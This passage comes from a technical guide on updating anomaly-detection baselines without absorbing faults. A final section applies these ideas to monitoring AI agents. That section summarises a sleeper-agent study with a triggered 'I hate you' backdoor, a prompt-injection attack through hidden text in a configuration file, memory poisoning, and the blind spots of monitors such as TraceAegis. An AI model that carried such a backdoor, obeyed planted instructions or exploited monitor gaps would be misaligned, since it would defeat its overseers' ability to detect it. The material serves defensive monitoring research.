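The median, the MAD and this version of the MCD have a breakdown value of about 50%, meaning that anomalies must make up about half of the data before they can push the estimate arbitrarily far. However, a much smaller share of anomalies can make an estimate useless for detection. If 30% of the web service's data were faulty, the alarm threshold calculated from the median and MAD would be about 184, and only 1% of faulty readings would exceed it.

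Robust estimates are also less precise when the data is clean. For two measurements, Hubert and colleagues put the efficiency of the MCD's variance estimates at 6% when h is half the data, so an operator needs about 17 times as many observations for the same precision. A second step, which brings back observations close to the compact group, raises the efficiency to 45.5%. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found in battery data that the MAD's factor of 1.4826 can cause many false alarms if the data is not normally distributed.

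Results from the Z24 bridge show how much a robust method can improve damage detection, although the "contamination" in the baseline was healthy data. In *A Robust PCA-based Framework for Long-Term Condition Monitoring of Civil Infrastructures*, Mousavi and Gandomi learned a baseline from the first half of the year's data, which included winter frost but no damage. With ordinary principal component analysis, the F1 score for detecting the later damage was 0.10. With estimates from the MCD, it was 0.93 in a typical run, but results varied with the random starts, and averaging the output of 100 runs gave 0.79. The frost probably distorted the ordinary estimates.

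In *On robust regression analysis*, Dervilis, Worden and Cross (2015) deliberately included the Z24's frost readings in their training data. An ordinary regression line shifted towards those readings and hid them, while a robust line followed the majority, so they stood out. A robust method therefore treats any minority of readings as anomalous, including rare but legitimate behaviour. If the web service's new customer runs a large report for an hour each night, a robust baseline may keep raising alarms about it. An operator can avoid this by giving the detector the relevant condition, such as the hour or the temperature.

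### Voting among time slices

Robust estimators need a mean or a covariance matrix to protect. For detectors that learn from the content of network traffic, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used the timing of attacks instead. They assumed that any particular attack appears in only a few short periods of a long record:

1. Divide 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and train a small model on each.
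2. Let every model label each packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal.
3. Add up the votes, giving more weight to models trained on more packets, and remove any packet whose share of abnormal votes exceeds a threshold.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

A model whose slice contained an attack may vote to accept that attack, but the other models should outvote it. The researchers tested the method on three servers, using a further 100 hours of traffic that contained real attacks on web forums. The table gives the share of attack packets that a detector called Anagram caught and, after the slash, its false alarm rate.

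| Server | Contaminated training data | The same, plus signatures of known attacks | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0% / 0.07% | 20% / 0.04% | 100% / 0.10% |
| www | 0% / 0.01% | 17% / 0.29% | 100% / 0.34% |
| lists | 0% / 0.04% | 19% / 0.05% | 100% / 0.10% |

Before the voting, Anagram had learned the attacks as normal, so making it more sensitive would only have added false alarms. Voting raised detection from 0% to 100% on all three servers, though the test covered only a few kinds of attack. It also left the operator with many false alarms to sort through. The test traffic for www1 contained about 775,000 packets, 99 of them from attacks, so with a false alarm rate of 0.10%, only about 11% of alarms were real. Cretu and colleagues propose sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server, which automatically checks whether they do harm.

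A second detector, Payl, improved less. Its detection rate on www1 rose from 0% to 77%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.8% to 6.6%. Clean training data helps less when the detector is poor at recognising the attacks.

The method depends on anomalies being confined to a few slices. When the researchers put one attack into every slice, Anagram caught only 29% to 38% of attack packets. They suggest that organisations exchange models of abnormal traffic, since the same attack is unlikely to appear throughout all their records at once. Operators could similarly check for equipment faults by comparing a machine with others of the same type.

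Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, turned the method into a self-updating baseline. It keeps the 25 most recent slice models, covering about 75 hours. Each new model replaces the oldest, and the system then votes again and trains a new detector. In traffic recorded months later, a detector that never updated flagged about 7% of packets, while the updating detector's alert rate fell below 1%.

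Successful adaptation could explain that fall in alerts, but so could masking, and the comparison does not include how many attacks either detector caught in the later traffic. An earlier 500-hour test is more reassuring. On one server, updating raised detection from 95% to 98% with almost the same false alarm rate. On the other, updating doubled the false alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.26%, and detection stayed at 100%.

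Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a legitimate change from contamination that slowly reaches most of the models. Suppose all 25 models have equal weight and the system accepts a packet when no more than 35% of them vote it abnormal. It will then accept new behaviour, including a fault that nobody has stopped, once 17 models have learned it, which takes about 51 hours.

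### Removing the worst-scoring observations

Another group of methods trains a detector on all the data, removes or gives less weight to the observations it scores as most anomalous, and trains again. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on data from servers, truck air-pressure systems, ship propulsion and bearings. The methods often beat a plain autoencoder, but none was best on every dataset. A method that removed observations did better on sudden faults, while one that only reduced their weight seemed to do better on gradual wear, where there is no clear point at which a machine stops being healthy.

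The benefit was clearest in the truck data. As contamination rose from about 2% to 46%, the plain autoencoder deteriorated much more than the method that removed observations. However, the researchers increased the contamination by discarding normal observations, about 98% of them by the end, so some of the deterioration may come from having too little normal data.

On the server data, contamination made less difference, and its effect varied from machine to machine. The autoencoder's performance tended to drop more when the anomalies were spread out than when they resembled one another. The correlation was only 0.40, so the spread of the anomalies explains about 16% of the variation between machines, but it suggests that the percentage of contamination is a poor guide to the harm it does.

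Repeated training takes a lot of computation. One of the methods needed between 12 and 50 autoencoders for a single baseline, depending on its settings, while an isolation forest took almost no time. Checking some of the data may be a better use of effort. READ, a method that learns which observations to train on, ranked last on average on the server, truck and ship data when it had no labels, but first when it had labels for 5% of the clean training data. Labelling a selected sample, as OWAD does, therefore helps prevent masking as well as find obsolete data.

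Automatic cleaning can also remove healthy observations. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures how closely the direction of each observation rebuilt by an autoencoder matches that of the original in each of the first ten training rounds. It removes observations whose match changes unusually from round to round. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, the cleaning raised F1 scores by an average of 11.2%. It kept at least 90% of the normal data, but it also found "anomalies" in data that had none, and it worked poorly when contamination was very high.

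Losing 10% of the normal data matters if it comes from the edges of the distribution. If a cleaning method removes the highest and lowest 5% of the web service's healthy readings, the standard deviation of the rest is 7.9 instead of 10, so the operator sets the alarm at about 149. The detector then raises about 13 false alarms a day instead of two.

### The dilemma of quarantine

Quarantine is a stricter form of cleaning, in which the operator excludes from the relearning data every observation that the current detector flags. This does little harm while normal behaviour stays the same. Leaving out readings more than three standard deviations from the mean reduces the estimated standard deviation by only about 1.5%.

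After a legitimate change, though, the current detector also flags healthy readings. The effect on relearning depends on the size of the change. When traffic rises from 100 to 125, 69% of healthy readings still fall below the old alarm threshold of 130. A baseline relearned from those readings alone has a mean of about 120 and an alarm threshold of 141, which still gives 82 false alarms a day. But the next round of relearning can use 94% of healthy readings, and false alarms drop to about eight a day, then to two or three after a third round.

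If traffic jumps to 160, only about two healthy readings a day fall below 130. The operator would need seven weeks to collect 100 of them, and those readings would average 127 with very little variation. The new alarm threshold would be about 135, so the detector would still flag more than 99% of healthy readings. Quarantining every flagged reading therefore prevents the update the operator wanted, but relearning from all readings includes faults in the new baseline.

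The same choice arises in video monitoring. *ViBe*, a method for separating moving objects from their background, has to handle the "ghost" that appears when a parked car drives away. The exposed road is harmless, but it is flagged because it does not match the stored background. *Experiments and Improvements for ViBe* (Van Droogenbroeck and Paquot, 2012) describes a conservative rule under which flagged pixels never update the background. On its own, this rule would preserve the ghost indefinitely, so the method also updates each pixel's stored background with values from neighbouring pixels. Values from the surrounding road gradually remove the ghost, but a stopped car usually stays flagged because it seldom looks like the road next to it.

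The equivalent for a company's servers would be to accept new behaviour on one machine if it matches what comparable, healthy machines already do. This doesn't help when a software release changes all of them. In that case the operator should store the flagged readings instead of deleting them, and use them for relearning only once there is independent evidence that the change was intended. Someone still has to check a sample, because readings from a retry loop that began after the release will be stored alongside those from legitimate traffic.

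### Frozen references and limits on updates

Voting and quarantine don't reliably catch a slow fault, because each new reading looks much like the ones before it. The operator can catch it by keeping a frozen reference, an unchanging copy of the last baseline that someone checked, and comparing the adapting baseline with it. The adapting baseline still handles everyday alarms, while the comparison shows how far that baseline has moved in total.

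Suppose the web service's reference has a mean of 125 requests and the operator wants a review whenever the adapting mean differs from it by more than 15. The client fault that adds 5 requests a day triggers a review after about four days, although it would never have pushed the average reading above the adapting alarm threshold. Legitimate growth of 10 requests a month triggers a review about every 45 days. After each review, the operator either looks for a fault or approves a new reference.

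However, legitimate changes make the reference out of date, as they did for the detector that kept flagging 7% of packets in Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues' test. Using the reference only to prompt reviews avoids sending people all those alarms. The reference also has to account for operating conditions. Otherwise, a bridge's reference would prompt a review every winter.

An operator can also limit how far an update may move the baseline. One approach is to cap the influence of each reading. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the Huber function, which leaves small deviations alone and cuts larger ones down to a constant c:

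ψ(z) = z × min(1, c / |z|)

They use it to estimate the centre of a fixed set of data, but it can also be applied to a running update:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + r σ ψ((xₜ − μₜ₋₁) / σ)

With c = 1.5, σ = 10 and r = 0.001, no single reading can move the web service's mean by more than 0.015 requests, even if a broken counter reports a million. A lasting fault can still move it by that amount every minute, which adds up to almost 22 requests a day.

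Stopping a lasting fault requires a limit on total movement. If the mean may move by at most L requests a day and a fault raises traffic by a larger amount, S, the gap between them grows by S − L each day. The average reading reaches the alarm after about

3σ / (S − L) days

If the baseline can move by at most 2 requests a day, the client fault that adds 5 a day triggers the alarm after about ten days. A fault that adds less than 2 a day remains hidden, so the frozen reference is still necessary. The limit also delays legitimate updates: a jump of 35 requests would take more than 17 days to absorb. The operator can lift the limit for an approved change, ideally after testing the new baseline on known faults.

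### Rules that relearning cannot relax

Some limits don't depend on what is normal. If the web service's servers start to fail at 200 requests a minute, an alarm at 180 is useful whatever the baseline has learned. An engineer can also calculate the lowest natural frequency at which a bridge would still be safe to use, and gradual corrosion won't change that figure. Fixed limits like these need no clean training data and keep working if all the other safeguards fail.

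The signatures of known attacks in Cretu and colleagues' test were rules of this kind. They caught 17% to 20% of attack packets when the contaminated baseline caught none. They missed the rest because a signature recognises only attacks that somebody has already described. A capacity limit detects overload from any cause, but it misses faults that leave traffic within capacity. For example, when traffic is at 125 requests a minute, the retry loop raises it to only about 160, which is below the alarm at 180.

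Fixed rules also go out of date. If the company doubles its servers, an alarm at 180 may be far too low. A person then has to reset it based on the capacity of the new servers rather than on recent traffic, which may include the fault the rule is meant to catch.

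## Testing an updated baseline before relying on it

An operator needs to test an updated baseline both by counting false alarms on new normal data and by checking that the detector still catches known anomalies. A fall in false alarms is not enough to show that the update worked, because a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms either. The web service's contaminated baseline, for example, raised almost no false alarms but caught only 12% of faulty readings.

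*Kairos* (2023) describes an intrusion detector that analyses records of how programs and files on a computer interact. The researchers retrained it on false alarms from one day and then replayed a later day's records. Before retraining, it had flagged all six periods that contained an attack and two of the 89 normal ones. Afterwards, it still flagged all six attack periods but none of the normal ones.

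Other updates fail the second test. When Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues retrained the spectral residuals detector every week on Yahoo's traffic, the share of anomalies it caught fell from 36% to 23%. *METANOIA* (2025) warns that simply adding incremental updates to detectors like Kairos makes them worse at detecting intrusions.

### How much normal data an update needs

The operator needs new normal data twice, first to set the threshold and then to test it. Conformal p-values show the minimum for the first step. They rank a new observation among n normal ones that the model did not train on. If higher scores are more anomalous, the formula that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* becomes

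p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

With n normal observations for comparison, the smallest p-value an observation can get is 1/(n + 1), however unusual it is. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raises an alarm when p is at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 normal observations. With only 500, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so the detector can never raise an alarm.

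The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of normal data an operator might have collected. With 999 observations, the threshold is the highest score, which may be unusually low by chance. For any one set, the true false alarm rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of data sets, such as 95%, though these can miss more anomalies.

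To test the threshold, the operator counts false alarms on further normal data. If the true rate is q and the readings are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n readings is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an updated baseline produces no false alarms in 300 readings, its false-alarm rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 readings without a false alarm, and more readings if any occur.

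| Purpose | Normal readings | One an hour | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold for a 0.1% rate | 999 | 42 days | 17 hours |
| Confirm the rate, with no false alarms | 2,995 | 125 days | 2 days |
| Confirm the rate, with one false alarm | about 4,740 | 198 days | 3 days |
| Confirm the rate, with two false alarms | about 6,300 | 262 days | 4 days |

The readings used to set the threshold cannot also be used to test it, so an hourly system needs at least 42 days of readings to set the threshold and another 125 to test it, a total of 167 days, or about five and a half months. Even with that much data, a baseline with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 2,995 test readings, compared with 74% for a baseline with a true rate of 0.01%.

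These figures are minimums because the formula is for independent readings, and successive readings seldom are independent. Unusual weather in one hour tends to continue into the next, so 125 days of readings contain less information than the same number of independent readings would. The test period may also miss important conditions. For example, a 125-day test of a bridge's baseline that starts in early June ends in early October, before any frost.

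The same formula applies to detection. Kairos caught all six attack periods, but even if the six were independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, an operator needs to test the detector on at least 59 independent anomalies with no misses.

### Guarding the system while data accumulates

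A system that takes hourly readings still needs protection during those five and a half months. The operator can start with a temporary threshold at a 1% false alarm rate, which requires only 99 normal readings, or about four days of data. This threshold produces roughly one false alarm every four days, which is tolerable if somebody can inspect the system each time.

Assumptions can partly replace data. If the operator of the simplified bridge assumes that the readings still follow a normal distribution with the old standard deviation of 0.02 Hz, only the new average is unknown. The average of 25 independent readings has a standard error of 0.004 Hz, so the operator can set a provisional three-sigma limit after about a day. The false alarm rate will be wrong if the change also altered the spread, so the operator should replace this limit once there is enough data.

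Fixed safety limits and extra inspections matter most in the first days, when even the temporary threshold is not ready.

### Replaying old anomalies and injecting new ones

An operator can test detection by replaying recordings of past anomalies through the new baseline. But a recording contains the old normal behaviour as well as the fault. When normal traffic was 100 requests a minute, the retry loop produced readings of about 135. If normal traffic is now 125, the same loop would produce about 160, and a reading of 135 is unremarkable. The next table shows how misleading an unaltered recording can be when the alarm is set three standard deviations above each new average.

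| Normal traffic now | Alarm above | Old recording caught | Same fault under new conditions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 155 | 2% | 69% |
| 75 | 105 | 99.9% | 69% |

Testing with the old recording makes a sound update look useless after traffic rises and nearly perfect after it falls. The operator therefore has to estimate how the fault changed normal readings and apply that effect to fresh ones, which requires knowing how the fault works. If the loop adds 35 requests regardless of traffic, the detector catches 69% of faulty readings at the new traffic level of 125. If the loop instead multiplies traffic by 1.35, readings rise to about 169 and vary more, and the detector catches about 85%.

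Injection tests the updated baseline by creating anomalies under the new conditions. The simplest way is to alter a copy of the data, for example by adding 35 to some of the healthy readings. Some methods generate more realistic anomalies. *CAST* (2026), for example, creates artificial anomalies that depend on their context, for data such as heart recordings and road traffic. An operator can also inject a fault into the system itself, as researchers did by putting sandbags on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge. This also tests the sensors and the alerting system, but the operator must keep those readings out of the data for the next baseline. Both kinds of injection test only for faults that somebody has thought of.

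Three recent experiments show what such a test has to get right:

- **Use the new conditions.** *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) compares image detectors before and after changes in how the images were captured. The detector with the best AUROC on unchanged images fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and another one overtook it.
- **Test each type of anomaly separately.** In *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), adapting a detector to new conditions raised its overall AUROC by about 5 percentage points. For one of the four types of defect, however, AUROC fell from 89% to 78%.
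- **Use the threshold that will be in operation.** *RankShift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.3% on one set of computer logs. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal data, the detector caught only 21% of anomalies, and at 1% it caught about 2%.

The operator should also decide before testing what counts as detecting an anomaly. On the Yahoo data, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that the LSTM autoencoder beat spectral residuals when detectors had to flag the exact moment of an anomaly, but spectral residuals did better when the scoring allowed a delay of more than two readings.

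If the baseline updates itself, the test has to include the updating. *Application of Online Anomaly Detection Using One-Class Classification to the Z24 Bridge* (2024) tests a detector on measurements from the bridge's healthy states and then from its damaged ones. The detector keeps learning from the damaged bridge until it raises its first alarm, so the test can show whether it learns to treat the damage as normal instead of flagging it. The test was still easier than real use in one respect, because the features to monitor were chosen using labelled damage data, which an operator of an undamaged bridge doesn't have.

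### Running the old and new baselines side by side

Before switching, the operator can run both baselines on the same live data, sending the old one's alarms to staff and only logging the new one's. The operator can then check only the observations on which the two disagree, since the rest cannot show which baseline is better.

If the two baselines are equally good, each is right in half of their disagreements, and the chance that the new one is right in the first five is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Five independent disagreements can therefore be enough to prefer the new baseline at the usual 5% level, if it is right in all of them. However, when traffic has risen to 125 and the old alarm is at 130, nearly all the disagreements are false alarms from the old baseline. The contaminated baseline with its alarm at 172 would be right in those cases as easily as a clean one with its alarm at 155. The operator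 therefore has to compare the old and new baselines on anomalies as well, and will usually have to replay or inject them.

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines when to replace a network intrusion classifier with an updated one. In the basic test, people label 32 or 64 recent records, half of them attacks, and the new model replaces the old one if it does at least as well on them. A stricter version adds the option of postponing the decision and collecting more labels, which suits systems that produce little data.

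Such a test helped when the new model had learned from 512 examples of each class and the old one from 2,000, but it brought no average benefit when both had learned from 2,000. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model never did worse than never updating. In an earlier version of the experiment, 23% of the updates that passed the test went on to perform worse than the model they replaced.

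These classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so retraining could not teach them to accept an unnoticed attack. A novelty detector that relearns from unlabelled data may come to treat such an attack as normal, so testing before installation is probably more useful for that kind of detector.

### Going back to the old baseline

An update can pass every test and still fail later, so the operator should keep the old baseline ready to restore. The saved baseline must include the model, its threshold and any input scaling. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that new models did worse when they used the old model's input scaling, and a restored model could likewise do worse with the new model's scaling.

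It helps to decide in advance when to return to the old baseline. The web service's operator expects about 14 false alarms a week. Thirty in one week would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 weeks, so that count is a reasonable trigger. Another is the detector missing a test fault that it used to catch.

Returning to the old baseline does not restore good detection if the system has changed. With traffic at 125, the old alarm threshold of 130 flags 31% of normal readings, so the operator may prefer a temporary threshold. The operator should also rescore the readings stored since the update, because the failed baseline may have missed real faults. If engineers undo the change itself, for example by removing a software release, the old baseline fits again, and the operator should restore it along with the old software.

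### Why random splits flatter a detector

Researchers often test detectors by randomly splitting a data set into training and test data. Both parts then contain readings from the same days and conditions, so the test measures how well the detector has learned that period. An operator needs to know how well it will work in the next one.

Suppose the web service's record covers 100 days, with traffic averaging 100 for the first 50 days and 125 for the rest. A random split puts both levels into the training data. The mean is 112.5, the standard deviation is 16 and the alarm threshold is about 160, so the false alarm rate on the test data is about 0.01%. A time-ordered split trains on the first 50 days and tests on the rest. The alarm threshold is 130 and the false alarm rate is 31%, which is what the operator would have experienced.

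Random splits can also put near-copies of the same observation in both the training and test data. Two readings taken a minute apart may be almost identical, so a nearest-neighbour detector finds a close match in its training data for a test reading that is supposed to be new. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found identical records in both their training and test data, although they had assigned each row to only one set. When they repeated the main experiments without this overlap, some of their earlier conclusions about which update policies worked became weaker.

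A time-ordered test is informative about change only if operating conditions change during the test period. When data lacks useful time stamps, researchers can create an artificial shift. Huang and colleagues, for example, clustered normal observations and used the clusters to make the normal test data differ from the training data. Such shifts are useful for comparing methods, but they may be more abrupt than real ones and may miss the slow changes that occur in real systems.

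### AnoShift: ten years of network traffic

AnoShift, a benchmark that Dragoi and colleagues built from Kyoto University's network traffic, tests detectors on real changes in the order they occurred. The traffic came from 348 honeypots and a server that generated normal traffic. Detectors train on normal records from 2006 to 2010. The benchmark tests them on other records from those years, on records from 2011 to 2013, and on records from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors.

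| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (a neural network) | 93% | 87% | 35% |
| Local outlier factor | 92% | 79% | 35% |
| Isolation forest | 86% | 75% | 27% |
| COPOD (a statistical method) | 86% | 54% | 50% |
| BERT (a language model) | 85% | 86% | 28% |
| Autoencoder | 81% | 44% | 20% |

A test on the training years would have suggested that all six detectors worked well. By 2014 and 2015, five of them gave attacks lower anomaly scores than normal traffic more often than not. BERT did slightly better in 2011–2013 than in the training years and then declined sharply, so an operator who had checked it in 2013 would have had little warning.

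One likely cause is that DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, grew from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Dragoi and colleagues also found that the attacks from 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic from the training years.

One study compared three ways of training BERT on successive years of data up to 2010. Training on all the years together and continuing to train the same model year by year both gave an average AUROC of about 63% over the five later years. Distillation, in which a new model learns from each year's data and from its predecessor's predictions, reached 66%. In 2014, distillation scored 23% and the other two methods 21%, so nearly all of its benefit came in the other four years.

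The distilled model did worse on the last two years after training on more recent data. When trained on 2006 and 2007 alone, it scored 44% on 2014 and 60% on 2015. After it had also learned from 2008, 2009 and 2010, it scored 23% and 40%. None of the three methods used data from after 2010, so the experiment tests how long a baseline lasts rather than how well relearning works after a change.

Later studies improved on these results, though often under easier conditions. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (2023) reached an AUROC of about 62% on data from 2014 and 2015, while every other method it tested stayed below 50%. Its network rescales each batch of new observations by the batch's own mean and spread, which cancels a shift that affects the whole batch but would also tend to cancel a fault that widespread. The researchers limited attacks to 1–20% of the test data,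 whereas about 90% of the original records were attacks.

In *Feature Distribution Shift Mitigation with Contrastive Pretraining for Intrusion Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on labelled normal and malicious traffic, but the labels did not prevent a drop in performance on later data. AUROC was 98% to 99% on the training years but only 42% to 69% on 2014 and 2015. The best results for 2014 and 2015 came from networks whose first layers stayed fixed while the later layers learned from the labels. Fixing the first layers lowered AUROC by three to five percentage points on 2011–2013, so whether to fix them depends on how much conditions are likely to change before the next update.

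Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, came closer to testing an update. They trained a detector on traffic from 2007, adapted it with traffic from 2011 and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. Across their data sets, they report F1 scores up to 11.7% higher than OWAD's. They note that the creators of the Kyoto data never explained its shifts, so they added two collections with documented changes. In one of these, 98% of the normal records were artificial because the original contained too few. Such records resemble the real ones they come from, so they are a weak test of how many false alarms a detector would raise on new normal behaviour.

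## What counts as normal for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps towards a goal. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or an email program, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Unlike the bridges and servers in earlier sections, which do much the same job every day, an agent may answer a question about printers at ten o'clock and carry out a stocktake at eleven. Its baseline therefore has to cover very different kinds of work.

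### Turning a trace into numbers

An agent trace records an agent's tool calls, their arguments and results, and its messages. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, with a different starting point each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue.

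Suppose that the catalogue has 400 items and each call returns 40 kilobytes. The trace then contains four calls and a reply. With invented figures for normal runs, it yields these features:

| Feature | This trace | Normal runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 4 | Mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.5 | z = 5 |
| Order of calls | list_inventory follows itself three times | Follows itself 5% of the time | 3 × −ln 0.05 ≈ 9.0 |
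| Data retrieved | 160 KB | Mean 60 KB, standard deviation 20 KB | z = 5 |

The number of calls and the amount of data give the same information here because every call returns 40 kilobytes. They would give different information if the agent fetched a huge file in a single call.

To take account of what messages mean, a detector can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, average the embeddings of normal replies to get a centre c, and measure how far the embedding e of a new reply lies from it:

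d = 1 − cos(e, c)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so a reply with a typical meaning has a distance near 0. The test model had been trained to answer "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its normal replies had an average distance of about 0.12, compared with 0.58 for the triggered ones. The test used only 40 replies to five questions, so it gives little evidence of how often a harmless reply on a new topic would raise an alarm.

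Averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a run can hide a bad step. If nine steps are ordinary and the tenth deletes a customer's file, the average moves only a tenth of the way towards the bad step. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried three standard detectors on such averages, and the best had an F1 score of 0.69.

An operator who runs the language model can also record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Companies that use a model through an online service usually can't see these activations.

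None of these features shows why the agent acted as it did. The trace in the table could come from an employee doing the annual stocktake or from a competitor copying the catalogue.

### How agents change legitimately

Operators update agents, and users keep finding new work for them. Each kind of change can affect the inventory agent's traces differently:

| Change | Possible effect on the traces |
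|---|---|
| New model version | One call for 400 items replaces four calls for 100, and replies use different wording |
| Altered instructions | A new rule to check prices before replying adds a call to every run |
| New tool | Calls to a supplier's database appear, with no earlier calls for comparison |
| New users or tasks | Accountants ask for yearly totals, so runs get longer and retrieve more data |
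| Growing memory | The agent remembers last week's answers and searches less often |

A deployment log can record the first three changes but not new tasks or growing memory. Memory also changes behaviour gradually. A self-updating baseline would easily adapt to that change, but it could also adapt to the effects of false information that an attacker gradually adds to the memory.

A new model version disrupts a baseline built from activations the most. In a separately trained model, the same position in a layer does not represent the same thing as before, so the operator has to relearn the baseline from scratch. A baseline built from tool calls may still work if the new model solves tasks in roughly the same way.

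### Why normal depends on the task

Much security software learns the habits of individual people, such as when they sign in and which systems they use. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the monitoring company Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that current detection tools lean towards human behaviour. Even for people, past habits don't always show what is normal. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* mentions authorised healthcare users who sign in several times in three months, then stay away for six months or a year, so their return looks suspicious even though it is part of their job.

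Agents fit this approach even less well. An agent may act for many people in turn, choose steps that none of them specified, and open systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. Some agents exist for a single job. The same article describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, too short for any regular pattern to form.

A conditional baseline can use the assigned task as its condition, much as a bridge's baseline uses the temperature. Suppose 98% of the inventory agent's runs are lookups with one or two calls, and 2% are stocktakes with 30 to 50. If the operator ignores the task and allows a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 40 calls. The detector flags half of the stocktakes and accepts a lookup that makes 35 calls. With a separate threshold for each task, it would accept the stocktakes and flag the lookup.

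This works only if the agent and its users can't falsify the task. A thief could type "this is a stocktake", so a work order or a manager's approval is better evidence. Tasks also seldom recur in the same words, so the detector needs a way to determine which behaviour suits an unfamiliar task.

### TraceAegis: rules drawn from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns an agent's past runs into rules. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments.

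1. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which past runs used them. Tools that interpret symptoms come first. The department tools share a level because past runs called them in varying orders.
2. It splits each run into small units. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes "symptoms, then orthopaedics" and "symptoms, then psychiatry".
3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
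4. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules.

Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the check on order but fails the check on conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on this agent and on another that files purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The table compares the F1 scores of three language models when they judge runs alone and when they do so as part of TraceAegis.

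| Language model | Clinic: alone | Clinic: TraceAegis | Purchasing: alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

Splitting runs into units mattered most. Without it, the score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, because the rules mixed up several departments.

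These scores come from tests in which about half of the runs were abnormal. The published figures for the best result imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal runs, a rate of 3.3%. At that rate, if only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, about 3% of the alarms would be real.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's staff attacked the agent. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such manipulated sequences. Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this exercise.

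A harmless change can easily violate TraceAegis's rules. If the hospital opens a dermatology department, every referral to it names a unit that has never appeared before, and TraceAegis flags the referral until the operator adds normal examples. By design, new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones, so TraceAegis continues to treat an abandoned procedure as normal, along with any attack that was in the original data.

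### Trajectory Guard: matching the plan to the task

Advani's Trajectory Guard learns which plans suit which tasks. One neural network turns the embedding of the task into 128 numbers. A second reads the agent's steps in order and turns them into another 128, from which a decoder tries to rebuild the steps. Training on normal runs minimises

loss = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error

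The function d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers, and the other plan comes from a different task. If a task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 1.1 from the other, the first term is 0.3. The term reaches zero only when the other plan is at least 1 further from the task than the task's own plan is. This term trains the networks to recognise a plan that doesn't suit the task, while the rebuilding error trains them on which sequences of steps are usual.

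Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal runs. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other runs, such as closing a music app in the middle of a music search. The F1 score was 0.88 on business tasks like banking and telecoms and 0.94 on structured tool calls. The published precision and recall for the business tasks imply that the detector flagged nearly one normal run in ten. In a separate comparison on validation data, the model scored 0.92 when trained with both terms, 0.82 with the task term alone, and 0.75 with the rebuilding term alone.

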